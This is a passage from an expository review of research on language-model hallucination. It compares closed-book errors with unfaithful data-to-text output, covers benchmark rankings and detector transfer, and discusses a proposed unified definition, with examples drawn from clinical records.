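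The record contains the right answer when a model distorts or omits a fact, but often doesn't when the model adds one. If the record doesn't mention diabetes, the model has no more basis for a statement about it than DeepSeek-V3 had for Kalai's birthday. Additions are therefore more like open-domain hallucination than distortions are, and letting the model say "not recorded" is like letting it say "I don't know" to an open-domain question.

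A model can also answer wrongly when the input it was given contains the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. The model processes the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE", not letter by letter. Their theory also covers this kind of error. For example, an older kind of model that predicts each word from only the previous two cannot use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of". If "he" and "she" are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. A model also lacks the information it needs when a patient's notes exceed its input limit and software cuts off the diagnosis.

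Many closed-book errors occur even though the model has stored the answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model consistently answered correctly. When they changed the prompt without changing the question's meaning, the model got some of the answers wrong. They tried to correct errors by steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state. This removed up to 22% of the errors on facts the model had stored, and less than 8% on facts it had not. In 9% to 43% of cases, the model gave a wrong answer with high certainty even though it had stored the right one.

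Stored associations can also override the question. Hu and colleagues asked models to choose between two similar scientists, using a description that fits both until a last fact rules one out. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" cannot be Einstein, but a model may pick him because it has often seen his name next to the theory. Eight configurations of leading models got 2.5% to 37.2% of 2,925 questions wrong when they had to reply with only a name. Many of them answered correctly when asked about the decisive fact alone.

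In another test, models have to recommend either walking or driving to a car wash 50 metres away. Many recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On 500 such everyday questions, the error rate ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. No record is involved, but the mechanism resembles a knowledge conflict, since the model follows a common association instead of the decisive information in the prompt. Stored knowledge therefore also intrudes in tasks other than data-to-text generation.

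**Fine-tuning.** Reference texts that go beyond their inputs can cause both kinds of damage, because they teach the model to add to its input and also teach it new facts. Training only the attention layers may reduce both. It protected stored facts in the study by Kaplan and colleagues, and it made models rely more on useful supplied sentences in the health-question experiments by Uzunoglu and colleagues. Both effects would be useful in a hospital model that should copy from records and learn no new facts, but the two studies used short answers and no records.

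When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned on 15,000 realistic instruction examples from Alpaca, factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with full training but only 0.9 points with attention-only training. However, a judge model preferred the attention-only model's responses less often, at 47.2% compared with 50.5% for the fully trained model. With self-distillation, accuracy fell 1.7 points and the judge preferred the responses 52.3% of the time.

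When a model turns a record into text, an evaluator can compare the two and list the facts the text omits. A one-line question doesn't supply facts to check against, so a model that declines to answer is unhelpful but hasn't omitted anything from its input. The difference is smaller for questions with several correct answers, where evaluators can measure recall against a reference list, and for long answers such as biographies.

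He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, argue that it should be possible to eliminate errors completely when the input is a fixed list of claims, because a checker has to search only that list. They gave models such lists and asked for biographies, explanations and summaries. In the tasks that required the text to include every claim and nothing more, even the best models produced a perfect text less than 30% of the time.

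The reported hallucination rate of over 70% of outputs overstates how much the models invented, because a text that omitted even one claim also counted as a hallucination. In the tasks that allowed omissions, up to 70% of the texts had no unsupported claims. The best models in the study were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models may do better. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that, even with the source available, both specially trained detectors and general models acting as judges still have difficulty identifying unfaithful output.

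Context-aware decoding, a remedy that contrasts a model's predictions with and without the input, can't help when there is no input. Search can help in that case by supplying missing knowledge, which turns a closed-book question into a grounded one. The model may then misreport what the search returned, so training it to be faithful to its input can also reduce factual errors.

He and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of texts, one based on a full list of claims and the other on the same list with some claims removed. The preferred text was the one that matched the list the model received, so the model had to use the list and could not learn a general preference for longer or more familiar text. Its F1 score on tasks that required every claim rose from 69.1% to 91.0%. When the model was part of a search system, its answers to ambiguous questions were 61.5% correct,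 up from 52.5%. In a system that drafted claims, verified them and rewrote the answer, the share of correct birthplace facts rose from 65.9% to 86.0%. The benefit depends on the quality of the retrieved or verified claims.

### Do the rankings agree?

Closed-book scores have risen quickly. In the first results, from November 2025, only a few frontier models had net scores above zero, and only slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By autumn 2026 the best score was 54, on a version of the test that had dropped questions most models could already answer.

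Even within this test, the order of the models depends on the measure. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions that a model did not answer correctly. But Argon's net score was no higher than 46, so it cannot have answered much more than 48% of the questions correctly. The companies' strengths have also changed. In 2025, Claude models stood out for low hallucination rates and Grok 4 for accuracy. A year later, a Claude model led on accuracy and Gemini models had the two lowest hallucination rates.

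Grounded tests check a model's output against the input it was given, so a model can do well on them without having stored any of the facts. Vectara, a company that sells search-based AI systems, gives models articles to summarise and checks the summaries against those articles. A newer leaderboard, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, adds question answering and data-to-text generation.

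For this reason the rankings may differ, and for small models they probably do. The 8-billion-weight model that He and colleagues trained was more faithful than every other open model in their comparison, including several with 70 billion weights. Closed-book accuracy seems to increase with model size. Artificial Analysis suggested that Grok 4's lead in 2025 might be due to its reported three trillion weights. The clinicians in the study by Seethakantha and colleagues also found more errors in summaries by GPT-5 than in those by an 8-billion-weight Llama model. These comparisons don't establish how the leading models of late 2026 would rank on a grounded test, but they do show that a hospital should not choose a model for describing records by its score on trivia.

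### Do detectors transfer?

Many detectors look for signs of uncertainty. The simplest run the same question through a model several times and flag answers that vary, which would have exposed the three different birthdays. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on questions that they had sorted by type of error. They called an error a semantic illusion if some rewording of the question produced the right answer, and a confabulation if none did and the model never expressed doubt. About ten rewordings were enough to make these labels fairly stable.

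The detectors gave higher scores to responses in which the model openly expressed doubt than to either type of confident error, so they were best at finding answers that a reader would already distrust. For confabulations, the network's internal signals were more informative than the wording or variation of the answers. Correction methods worked far better on semantic illusions, which is plausible because the model had the right answer available.

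Internal probes transfer to some extent within closed-book questions. Simhi and colleagues trained probes to recognise errors on stored facts, and these also worked with a type of prompt not used in training. But they were tested only on trivia questions without a supplied text, so the result does not show that such a probe would find an unsupported line in a patient summary. It is also untested whether the probes described earlier, which were trained on grounded text, would work on closed-book questions.

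Transfer is likely to be only partial. If a model has learned to write "heart size is normal" in 90% of X-ray reports regardless of the image, about nine in ten sampled reports will contain the phrase, and a consistency check will detect little wrong. A guessed birthday varies between samples because no single date is much more likely than the rest, but an addition learned from reference texts can be as stable as a fact. Some closed-book errors are equally stable, and Simhi and colleagues found that confident errors on stored facts recurred across prompts more consistently than other errors.

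When a model writes from a record, a detector can also compare the probability of a word with and without the record, or check whether the model attended to the relevant field. These checks provide some of the most direct evidence of whether a statement came from the input, but a single detector for both situations could not use them because closed-book answers have no record.

### A single definition for both

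Liu and colleagues argue that one definition can cover both kinds of error if researchers make three choices explicit. The reference world is whatever determines whether a statement is true. The view is the part of that world available to the model. The conflict policy determines which source takes priority when two conflict. An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under these choices.

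In the patient example, the reference world is the record, which the model sees in full and which overrides general medical knowledge. For a question about the 2023 Nobel Prize, the reference world is the official list of winners, and the model's view of it is empty. The definition thus treats the absence of an input as one setting among several, which makes some useful experiments easier to describe. For example, a researcher could keep Buzz Aldrin's birthplace fixed in the reference world and show the model that birthplace, a counterfactual one, or none.

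The strongest practical argument for the definition is that it requires benchmark authors to say what they are measuring, which many currently do not. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

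The definition fits data-to-text generation imperfectly. It covers only claims in the output, so a summary that leaves out ramipril contains no hallucination. It also misses some additions, because a claim can be true, false or unknown, and only false claims count as hallucinations. In one example, Liu and colleagues class a model's invented population of two million for the fictional country of Freedonia as unknown.

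By the same reasoning, the claim that a patient has type 2 diabetes would be unknown if the patient's record doesn't mention it. The claim would be false only if the evaluator declared the record complete, as Liu and colleagues do for a news article in another example, but medical records are rarely complete. An evaluator who uses the shared definition for records would have to add a rule that unsupported claims count as errors even when their truth is unknown, and would have to count omissions separately.
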